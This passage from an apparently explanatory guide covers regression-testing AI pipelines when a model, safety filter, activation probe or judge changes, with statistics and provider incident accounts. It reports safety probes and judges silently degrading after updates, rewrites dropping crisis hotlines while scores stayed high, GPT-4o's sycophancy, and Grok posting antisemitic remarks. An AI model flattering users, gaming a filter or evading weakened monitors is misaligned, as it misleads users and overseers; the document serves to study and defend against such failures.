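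More seriously, reviewers who read 109 of the rewrites found cases related to self-harm in which the rewrite dropped a hotline or other crisis resource that the original answer gave. The records don't show how often this happened. It is unsurprising, because the scoring gave a prompt no credit for keeping a phone number. Sentences about crisis lines also tend to mention suicide or self-harm, so removing them may make an answer more likely to pass the filter. A new filter that is stricter about those words could make the omissions more common while every score stays high.

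### Filters that read a model's internal activity

Some filters are activation probes, small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a request instead of any text. A probe takes less compute to run than a second language model and can detect signs that never appear in the answer. But replacing the model that phrases the answer changes these numbers, even if the answers stay the same word for word. A completely different model usually needs a new probe, and most of the research concerns updates to the same model.

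Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open-weight models, then left the probes unchanged while updating the models in twelve ways. Duan measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random item it should flag above a random item it should pass. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Compressing the models lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests, while fine-tuning (further training on new examples) did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal data degraded most, and probes for refusals degraded least.

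Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there but had moved. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labelled data, called realignment. It runs the same text through the old and new models and learns to convert the new model's activity into the old model's form. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in one set of tests, though the standard was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the score above 0.70.

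AUC measures how well the filter's scores rank harmful requests above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold for blocking. If an update raises every score by the same amount and the threshold stays the same, AUC doesn't change, but the filter blocks more harmless requests.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in 18 comparisons between older and newer versions of public models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests before the update and did not change it afterward. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so none of the 18 would have counted as damaged under Duan's criteria.

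Shire and Kim repaired the threshold by running stored harmless requests through the updated model and resetting the threshold to flag 1% of them. This needed no new labels and brought the false alarm rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons in the first half of the study. Realignment alone was less reliable. With one of two conversion methods, the false alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold. Measuring how much harm the probe now misses still requires labelled harmful requests.

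Researchers are also trying to make probes portable between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each text by how far the internal activity it produces lies from the activity produced by a fixed set of reference texts, which an operator can run through any model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) used unlabelled text to move probes between 30 pairs of models. The transferred probes beat chance on the main tasks, but a guardrail needs to do far better than that. A closer match between two models' activity also did not mean that a probe transferred better. Filters that check text are easier to keep when a model is replaced, as Duan notes, though they have no access to the model's internal activity.

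### Tests for a new phrasing model or filter

The tester should run the old and new phrasing models on the same requests, first with the existing prompt and then with a revised one. People or a judge model should count refusals, warnings and referrals to help separately, because a new model can give more warnings but fewer referrals, for example. The requests should include ordinary questions written by people who know the subject. Maxwell exposed Tessa's fault by asking how it helped people, which a specialist could have asked before launch.

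Next, the new model's answers go through the filter, and people label a sample of the answers it passed as well as those it blocked, because the blocked answers alone would show the false alarms but none of the misses. The sample should include long answers and every language and format the new model produces. Safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process, help show whether the filter blocks too much.

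If both components are changing, the tester needs results for all four combinations. These invented figures are for 100,000 requests.

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old phrasing model | 100 leaks, 2,000 false alarms | 60 leaks, 2,500 false alarms |
| New phrasing model | 200 leaks, 2,000 false alarms | 80 leaks, 6,000 false alarms |

The new pair leaks less than the old pair but blocks three times as many good answers, so the new filter's threshold may need adjusting. The table also shows that the operator should install the new filter first, because installing the new phrasing model first would double the leaks until the new filter is installed too. The new phrasing model could also end up paired with the old filter if the operator later had to restore that filter.

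The code that reads the filter's verdict needs its own tests. The tester can feed it an empty reply, a reply cut off halfway, a verdict with an added sentence and a refusal to judge, and confirm that each one blocks the draft and alerts someone. Giving the filter a model name that doesn't exist shows what would happen if its model were retired. The tester should also count unreadable replies from the new filter separately from its wrong verdicts. A useful rule from Hu and colleagues' own grading is to count any answer with a missing harm label as harmful, so that a broken grader can't improve the results.

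The tester should try a new filter on examples that its developers probably didn't train it on, such as past failures from the operator's own product. If the pipeline rewrites flagged answers, the tester should select original answers that contain a phone number, a warning or a referral, and check that the rewritten versions keep them. For an activation probe, the tester runs stored harmless requests through the new model to reset the probe's threshold, then runs labelled harmful requests to measure how many the probe misses.

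The new filter can then run on real traffic without affecting it. Databricks, which sells software for managing data and AI, offers a mode that records a guardrail's verdicts but doesn't block or change anything. The old filter should keep blocking in the meantime, and people should read the answers on which the two disagree. They should also read some answers that both filters passed, since comparing verdicts can't reveal a failure that both missed.

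## Testing the whole system before the change goes live

A component that passes its own tests can still make the pipeline less safe, so the operator has to test the whole system before releasing a change. The operator should prepare test cases and written limits, and save the old system's outputs, before there is a change to test. It can then compare the two systems even if the old model is no longer available. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that four in five migrations in open-source applications that relied on retired models happened after the old model had become unavailable.

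### Mapping the change

Testing begins with a list of everything that receives the changed model's output. If the pharmacy chatbot gets a new summariser, the new summaries go to the phrasing model and to the filter that compares answers with their source. The phrasing model's drafts then go to code that checks links, to the filter and finally to the user, so a change in the summaries can affect all of these.

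One model may also do several jobs, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in GOV.UK Chat. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends retesting every prompt whose model changes, even if nobody has edited the prompt.

The operator should also record the exact version of every model, prompt, document index and threshold in both systems. If two things change together, the operator can't tell which one caused a difference. Badagi and colleagues therefore advise testing the new model with the existing prompts first and changing the prompts in a separate test. Even small prompt edits can greatly affect results. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to a prompt for answering from documents with citations. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B then passed 9 of 30 cases, down from 26. An operator who had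 replaced the model on the same day might well have blamed the new model for the drop.

### Writing the limits

Next, before seeing any results, the operator sets rules for what would be acceptable. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, call these rules production contracts. They group the test cases by risk and compare each group's results with its own limit instead of using an overall average. A "compatibility gate" then holds back any change that breaks a limit until someone reviews it. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of tests of its database code, format all its structured output correctly and produce no security violations.

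Chishti and colleagues tested the method in a small trial, running 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models, by hand, through the public website. The code for logins and databases stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output varied more. One model wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its results in extra data. The trial shows that separate groups can reveal different problems, but not that the gates prevent harm. The researchers also chose their thresholds by intuition.

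*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists risks to start from: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, bias, instability after a change, and deliberate misuse. Zhou developed the framework partly from work on an assistant for clinical research software. Nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations, and it sets no thresholds, so each operator has to choose its own. The pharmacy chatbot's thresholds might look like this.

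| Risk | What counts as a failure | Limit for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose or missing warning | A pharmacist judges the final answer unsafe | None in 3,000 questions about doses |
| Advice outside its job | The chatbot diagnoses an illness | At most 1 percentage point worse than the old system |
| Private data | An invented patient's details, planted in the documents, appear in an answer | None in 300 attempts |
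| Needless blocking | An acceptable answer doesn't reach the user | At most 2 points worse than the old system |
| Broken format | Code can't read a model's reply | At most 1% of replies, all of them blocked |

Some of these limits are absolute and others are relative to the old system. A relative limit suits a common, minor failure that users already tolerate. It is a poor fit for dangerous doses, because the old system may have been unsafe too.

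### Building the regression set

A regression set should combine past incidents, successful red-team attacks and ordinary requests. Zhou recommends freezing the set and running it whenever the model, a prompt template or the document-ranking method changes, or after a major update to the documents. Badagi and colleagues would check previously fixed failures first, since a fix written into the old model's prompt may no longer work.

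Each test case should include the question, any earlier conversation, the version of the documents, the facts the answer must contain, the statements it must not contain, and the severity of a failure. The old system's answer is a poor standard because a different answer may be just as good. Zhou likewise checks the new outputs against the same rules as before and doesn't require identical text.

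Some of the most useful cases come in pairs that look alike but need different answers, which Commey calls hard negatives. For the pharmacy, two questions might be identical except that one is about a ten-year-old and the other about a twenty-year-old. Zhou uses similar pairs to look for bias, changing only a detail such as the patient's ethnicity and checking whether the advice changes without a medical reason.

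Past failures show where the old system was weak, but the new one may fail elsewhere. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) found that attacks developed against one generation of a model rarely worked on another, so a system that resists the old attacks still needs new red-teaming. Developers also tend to adjust prompts until the regression set passes. The final test therefore needs some cases that nobody used during development.

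The ordinary requests should be a random sample of real traffic, with personal details removed. Only this part of the set can give a direct estimate of how often users would see a failure. The incidents and attacks are deliberately difficult, so a 4% failure rate on them doesn't mean 4% of users will get a bad answer.

### Running both systems

The tester sends every case through both the old and new systems, using the same documents and settings, and saves what each stage received and produced. Scores from last year's release aren't a good baseline, because the documents or the supplier's software may have changed since. The people who grade the answers shouldn't know which system produced them.

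An end-to-end test can miss a weakened safeguard. Suppose the old system drafts 5 unacceptable answers in 500 requests, the new one drafts 15, and the filter catches all of them. Users would see no unacceptable answers from either system, but the new one needs the filter to catch three times as many. Testers can find this difference by comparing the saved drafts.

They also help to locate faults. Badagi and colleagues recommend checking the earliest stages first, since an earlier mistake often causes a bad answer. If the retriever missed the page about children, rewriting the phrasing prompt won't help. If the retriever found the right page but the answer contradicted it, the phrasing model is more likely to be the cause. The tester can check a suspected cause by giving the new system one saved output from the old system, such as its summary, and seeing whether the fault disappears.

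### What average scores hide

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often a model upgrade makes individual answers worse. They ran 900 test items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name in the requests. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 instruction-following tasks. They compared three upgrades, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and from GPT-5.4 directly to Sol.

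Xu and Wu classed an item as reliably worse if its share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of items. To check this method, they randomly shuffled the old and new models' results 1,000 times, and the method found no reliable changes in any of the shuffles.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
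|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
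| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in each of those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items became reliably worse. An operator who looked only at the average would have approved all six changes.

Xu and Wu scored the instruction-following tasks in two ways. Strict scoring checks a response exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring repeats the checks after removing superficial differences in format. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the strict average fell by 3.9 points but the loose average fell by only 0.04, so nearly all of the decline was in exact formatting.

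Strict scoring is the right choice for any output that code has to read. An extra symbol that a person may not notice can stop code from reading a filter's verdict.

These regression rates are probably higher than an ordinary product would see. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were often right only some of the time, because only such items can reveal a change. They studied one supplier, and they measured knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, not safety. The 20-point threshold is too coarse for dangerous failures. If a system that never recommended an overdose began to do so in 5% of runs, the case wouldn't count as a regression.

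Some evidence suggests that upgrades change safety behaviour too. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that updated GPT and Claude models refused substantially fewer requests by default than their earlier versions, while a newer Qwen model refused more. A model that refuses less may be helping with more harmless requests or more harmful ones, so a tester has to read its answers to find out which.

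### Rare failures and repeated runs

A model's output varies between runs, so running each case once gives weak evidence. When Xu and Wu looked at a single response per model for each item, they could confirm none of the 457 reliable changes in their nine comparisons. Single runs also failed to show most of the regressions, since only 87 of the 202 reliable ones appeared as a correct answer turning into a wrong one.

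If a fault appears in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that appears in 5% of runs has a 92% chance of showing up at least once in 50 runs, but only a 23% chance in five. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they thought suggested an unannounced change by the supplier. With so few runs, an occasional fault that had been there all along could produce the same result.

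Even a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. For 300 trials, that limit is about 1%, so a service with 10,000 requests a day could still produce nearly 100 failures a day. A single failure in those 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, which is where the figure for dangerous doses in the pharmacy's table comes from.

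The trials must be independent. Running 30 questions ten times each is not the same as running 300 different questions, because it reveals nothing about the questions left out. Repeated runs are good for investigating a known danger, but different questions are better for finding new dangers and estimating how common they are.

Testing only a high-risk type of request can give a much tighter bound. Suppose 0.5% of the pharmacy's requests are about children's doses. If 300 randomly chosen requests of this type produce no failures, the failure rate for the type is below about 1%, so these failures make up less than about 0.005% of all requests. A random sample of all traffic would need about 60,000 trials without a failure to support the same bound. The calculation covers only failures on children's doses, and it depends on the 0.5% being accurate.

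### Comparing results case by case

For more common failures, the operator needs to know whether the new system is worse than the old one or only did worse by chance. Suppose both systems answer the same 500 cases.

| | New system passes | New system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old system passes | 425 | 25 |
| Old system fails | 10 | 40 |

The pass rate has fallen from 90% to 87%. A test that treated these as two unrelated samples would put the difference down to chance. But they aren't unrelated, and the 465 cases with the same result in both systems give no information about which system is better. McNemar's test uses only the 25 new failures, b, and the 10 repaired ones, c:

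(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (25 − 10)² ÷ (25 + 10) ≈ 6.4

Values above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally good, so the new system is very probably worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a version of the test that looks only for deterioration in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. It treats each changed case as a coin toss and calculates the probability that a fair coin would give at least 25 heads in 35 tosses, which is about 0.8%.

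A few changed results are normal. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model, or ran it with different software or hardware, between 1.3% and 2.8% of results on a large benchmark changed. One compressed copy changed 8.7% of results with no overall loss, while another changed 9.0% and was clearly worse. This test therefore depends on the balance between new failures and newly correct results, not on the total number of changes.

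If the operator runs each case several times, they need a rule for combining the runs into one result. For safety cases, a sensible rule is that one bad answer fails the case, provided both systems get the same number of runs.

The number of cases needed depends on how large a loss the operator wants to detect and on how many results change. The figures below use a formula from Kübler and colleagues. They give an 80% chance of detecting a real loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

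| Loss in pass rate to detect | 5% of results change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 120 | 250 | 500 |
| 2 points | 770 | 1,550 | 3,090 |
| 1 point | 3,090 | 6,180 | 12,370 |

Commey's rule of thumb is to use 400 to 600 test cases per system to detect a five-point difference. Testing both systems on the same cases can reduce this number, for example to about 250 if 10% of the results change.

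The operator should decide how many cases to test before starting. Checking the results after every few cases and stopping when they look convincing makes false conclusions much more likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a standard 5% test after each new observation, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

### Keeping the judge the same

Few operators can have people read thousands of answers, so a judge model usually grades most of them. Replacing the judge at the same time as the component can hide a regression. Suppose 5% of the old system's answers are unacceptable and the old judge catches 90% of those, so the reported rate is 4.5%. If 8% of the new system's answers are unacceptable but a new judge catches only half of them, the reported rate falls to 4% even though the system has become considerably worse. The old judge, if it still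 caught 90%, would have reported 7.2% for the new system.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) shows how much a judge's grades can change when its model is replaced. The study had successive versions of several models grade how relevant passages were to search queries, using the same prompts, and compared their grades with people's. With one prompt, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with people's grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one collection and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another.

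In that upgrade, 28.0% of judgements went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the old judge's correct judgements, but the overall fall in agreement is too large for that, so it must be a share of all judgements. That would mean the new judge got nearly half of the old judge's correct judgements wrong. In the upgrade from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of judgements went from right to wrong. The prompt also mattered. With a more detailed set of grading questions, GPT-5 mini agreed with people more often than GPT-4o mini did, although 11.5% of judgements still went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues conclude that every update needs a new check against human grades.

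A new judge may be more lenient than the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on examples of known quality. If all the scores have moved up or down together, the operator can adjust them. If the ranking has changed, the operator must score everything again with the new judge. If nearly all the scores are the same, the operator shouldn't use the new judge.

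Even a small fixed set of examples can help detect a change in the judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an upgrade within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and rescoring 20 essays detected four of the study's five shifts. Li explains that the examples must stay fixed because a change in the product can't affect old answers that people have already graded, so if the judge scores those answers differently, the judge itself has changed.

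If the supplier retires the judge, the operator can check a new judge against human grades, then have it grade saved answers from both systems. Commey advises choosing a judge from a different family from the models under test, because models tend to favour answers from their own family.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge's verdicts may match people's intentions less well when the cases it receives change. A new phrasing model may write in a style the judge has never graded, so people should label a sample of the new system's answers too.

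They should use those labels to measure the judge's own errors. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, did this when they replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a commercial question-answering service with 5.3 million chats a month. On their own test questions, the best automatic judge accepted about 90% of correct answers but also 38% of wrong ones. If a judge makes the same errors on both systems, then

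reported difference = true difference × (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

With those figures, a true loss of 10 points would appear as a loss of about 5. Casey and colleagues used statistical methods to correct for this and for the small number of human grades. They discarded one public test set because it produced too few wrong answers to measure the judge's errors.

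### Deciding whether to release

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that a new system is safe, because a small test can miss a large loss. Suppose the operator runs only 50 cases and finds three new failures and one repair. McNemar's statistic is 1, well below the 3.84 needed for significance, but the results are compatible with a true loss of roughly 10 percentage points.

A non-inferiority margin avoids this problem. The operator decides in advance how much worse the new system may be, then releases it only if the data rule out a larger loss. For paired cases, the upper limit of the loss is approximately

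(b − c) ÷ n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here n is the number of cases, and the limit has 95% confidence. In the example with 500 cases, the estimated loss is 3 points and the upper limit is 4.9 points. The new system would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 2 points. McNemar's test has already shown that the new system is probably worse, so passing would mean only that the loss is small enough for the operator to accept. Because the margin can decide whether the system passes, the operator must choose it before seeing the results.

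Casey and colleagues applied a stricter rule. They required evidence that a replacement was better than the old model, so they rejected any model whose 90% interval included a loss in correctness. This eliminated three candidates. A five-point margin would have kept two of them, Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B, whose worst plausible loss was 4.75 points, but not Nova Micro, which might have been 15.9 points worse. The strict rule was workable because several other candidates clearly beat the old model. The team also rejected two models that couldn't reliably follow the required format and one that was too slow. They chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite for processing files.

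Severe failures need a separate limit. A margin of two percentage points on 500 cases would allow up to ten more failures if the operator knew the rates exactly, and all ten could be dangerous doses. For the pharmacy, any confirmed dangerous dose should stop the release, whatever the other results. Someone should also read every new failure, because McNemar's test counts an overdose and a clumsy sentence equally.

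A system can fail a minor limit by chance. If an operator tests six risks separately, each with a 5% false alarm rate, an unchanged system has about a 26% chance of failing at least one. After such a failure, it is sensible for the operator to run a second test on new cases, with the number of cases fixed in advance. Repeating the original test until the system passes would defeat the test's purpose.

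When the new system breaks a limit, the operator can revise the prompt, change another stage, keep the old model longer or switch off the risky function. After any fix, the operator must rerun the whole regression set, since the fix may break something else. The final record should include the versions, the results, any regressions the operator accepted and who accepted them. A system that passes can go to a small share of users first.

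### Testing with a small budget

Running 500 cases five times through two systems takes 5,000 requests, most of which call several models. People's time still often costs more than those requests. Commey roughly estimates that grading 1,000 answers costs $10 to $50 with a judge model and more than $1,000 with people.

Testers can reduce the work in several ways with little risk. Ordinary code can check formats, links and required numbers before a judge model evaluates the answers. If only the phrasing model has changed, testers can reuse saved search results for most runs and do fewer full end-to-end tests. Human reviewers can concentrate on new failures, disagreements between the systems, and a random sample of answers that passed.

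Dropping test cases whose results never change is riskier. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a large benchmark and removed the questions on which its result never varied. This cut the benchmark by more than 40%, and the remaining questions still detected most of the changes that compression caused. But the method would also remove a dangerous request that the old model always refused, which is one of the most important cases to keep. It suits compressed copies of the same model better than a replacement from another supplier.

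The amount of testing can also depend on the change. Zhou suggests full regression tests and red-teaming for a new supplier, and a smaller set for a minor edit to a prompt. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives some support for testing a new supplier's model more heavily, as it found that refusals were more stable within model families than between them. But a new version from the same supplier still needs a proper test, given the large changes within the GPT and Claude families described earlier.

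An operator with a very small budget should keep the severe cases, the previously fixed failures, a sample of ordinary requests and a check of what happens when the filter fails. It can drop public benchmarks and detailed grading of style. If the operator has the budget for 1,000 runs of the new system and has saved the old system's answers, it might run ten severe cases 50 times each, 300 different risky requests once each and 200 ordinary requests once each.

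For each of the ten severe cases, this plan has a 92% chance of revealing a fault that appears in 5% of runs. If the 300 risky requests produce no failures, the failure rate for requests of that kind is probably below 1%. The 200 ordinary requests are enough to reliably detect only a loss of about 5.6 points or more, assuming that 10% of the results change. An operator that has promised its users that the loss won't exceed one point would need thousands more ordinary requests.

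## Testing again after launch

A launch test covers one configuration, a particular combination of models, prompts, documents, thresholds and code. Configurations change, sometimes without the operator's knowledge, and operators can't tell from the scores of the separate parts whether a change has made the whole system less safe. If all this is true, the launch results gradually stop being evidence about the system people are using, and the system needs to be tested again.

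### Whether the evidence really expires

Test results normally carry over to systems that are similar enough. No sensible operator would repeat 3,000 tests after correcting a spelling mistake on one page, even though this creates a new configuration. But small changes sometimes have large effects, as Commey's general-purpose prompt rules did. Requests also change, even if the system stays the same. If a new painkiller goes on sale in March, a random sample of February's questions won't include any about it.

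Operators change their configurations all the time by editing prompts and documents. There is less evidence that providers change models without notice, partly because customers can rarely prove it. Badagi and colleagues write that providers don't always publish a changelog when they update a hosted model, but their only example is an imagined travel assistant that stops putting non-stop flights first. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year and didn't proactively announce the one in April 2025 because it expected the effect to be subtle. But ChatGPT is a consumer product, and developers who build on OpenAI's models can choose versions that change less.

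Earlier sections gave evidence for the premise about component scores, such as the car detectors that got worse when a better disparity model fed them. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) adds the case of a router that predicts well on average which model suits a request, yet sends the most dangerous requests to the cheap model. The premise doesn't apply to fixed rules, such as the £100 limit on refunds.

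Evidence gathered at launch weakens when something changes, rather than on a particular date. An operator who knew about every change could rely on testing after each one. Tests at fixed intervals are meant to catch the changes the operator doesn't know about.

### Whether pinning a version is enough

Many operators pin the model by choosing a dated snapshot. Pinning prevents most changes to the model itself and makes faults easier to trace because it removes one possible cause. These operators may see daily testing as a waste of money, but OpenAI recommends using pinned versions and evaluations together, according to a copy of its reference pages hosted by Apidog.

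One weakness of pinning a model version is that the version is eventually retired. OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 mini on 10 December 2026, after 16 months. In *Clarification needed*, a developer using that snapshot in production asked whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would still work after the shutdown. Retirement notices can also be confusing. *Deprecation notice*, which reproduces an OpenAI email about another batch of retirements, includes a correction saying that the embedding model text-embedding-3-small is not being retired. An operator who had acted on the mistake might have started re-encoding every document needlessly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* warns that preview models may be retired with as little as two weeks' notice.

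A pin also fixes only the model, so the operator's prompts, documents and code can still change, as can the provider's servers. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and freezes the software and documents has much less need for scheduled tests. Even then, it should check occasionally whether its users have started asking different questions.

### Four incidents at model providers

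Four incidents at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic show how faults get past testing. None consisted only of replacing one model in a retrieval pipeline, and the accounts come mostly from the companies responsible. Companies choose which faults to explain in public, so these accounts can't show how often such faults occur.

OpenAI released its GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

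OpenAI's update did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. This was further training of one model, so it is only an analogy for changes to separate parts of a pipeline. It does show a limit of repeated testing, because the model would presumably have passed the same tests again the next day. OpenAI found the problem by watching live use and reading users' feedback over the weekend.

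In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after a code update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the update, made on the night of 7 July, changed code upstream of the bot and brought back old instructions. These told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

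In a letter to members of Congress obtained by Jewish Insider, xAI's head of legal affairs wrote that the company had not changed the model's parameters and that the fault was "isolated to the bot's integration layer on X". If so, testing the model alone would have found nothing wrong. But Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports a change that xAI's account omits. A few days earlier, according to Czopek, the company had also changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The published accounts don't separate the effects of the two changes. A similar failure had occurred that May, after which xAI promised checks to stop anyone changing Grok's prompts without review. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asks what had become of those checks.

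Pinning would not have helped with the faults described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, because they were in the software that ran the models. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. A routine change to how the system spread requests across servers then made this more common, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A separate fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

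The third fault resembles the cancelling errors that Wu and colleagues described. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a problem in how the software chose the next word. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users had been complaining since early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Anthropic reports lower quality, not unsafe answers, so the incident is better evidence about detecting faults than about guardrails.

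Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes the case closest to a model swap. While preparing its programming assistant, Claude Code, for the wordier model Opus 4.7, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. The line passed several weeks of internal tests and went live with the new model on 16 April. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the line lowered performance by 3% on both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

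The same account describes a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews, automated end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch it. The bug appeared only in these idle sessions, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where engineers looked for it. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get.

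### Releasing a swap in stages

Tests before launch miss some faults, so a careful operator limits how many people a new system can reach while looking for the rest. In a shadow run, the new system receives copies of real requests, but users see only the old system's answers, so the new system's mistakes don't reach them. The operator has to pay to run both systems and must disconnect the new one from any tool that takes actions, such as sending emails. A shadow run also tests long conversations poorly, because users' follow-up questions respond to the old system's answers.

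The operator can then give the new system to a small share of users. Assigning users is better than assigning requests, which exposes more people to the new system. If a random 5% of requests go to it, someone who makes 20 requests has a 64% chance of reaching it at least once. Anthropic's routing fault had a similar effect. It never affected more than 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

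Giving a new model only a small share of the traffic produces evidence slowly. In the earlier service, which handles 10,000 requests a day, 1% of drafts are unacceptable and the filter misses 5% of those. If a new phrasing model received 5% of the traffic and tripled the unacceptable drafts, leaks from that share would rise from one every four days to three every four days, which nobody would notice for weeks. Unacceptable drafts would rise from 5 a day to 15, so people who read the saved drafts, including a sample of those the filter passed, could see the difference within a few days.

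Before each stage, the operator should write down which conditions would make it roll back the change. For the pharmacy chatbot, these might be a single confirmed dangerous dose, twice as many unacceptable drafts as before, or more than 1% of filter verdicts that the code can't read. Someone on duty needs the authority to roll back without calling a meeting. OpenAI's trial with a small group of users showed that metrics alone aren't enough, and the company has since promised to block a launch over testers' doubts even when the metrics look good. Anthropic is adding "soak periods", in which a change must run for a set time before it spreads further, which helps with faults that take time to appear, such as the one in idle sessions.

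Some experimental evidence supports releasing upgrades in stages, though it comes from robotics. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects, and produced 42 new versions of these skills. They planted faults in 24 and left 18 sound. They then screened each new version by comparing it with the old one on four points: whether the rest of the system could still call it, whether it needed new permissions, whether it behaved differently, and whether the system could still recover from a failure. Screening blocked 18 of the 24 faulty versions and none of the sound ones. The six faulty versions it missed had mild faults and scored close to the threshold.

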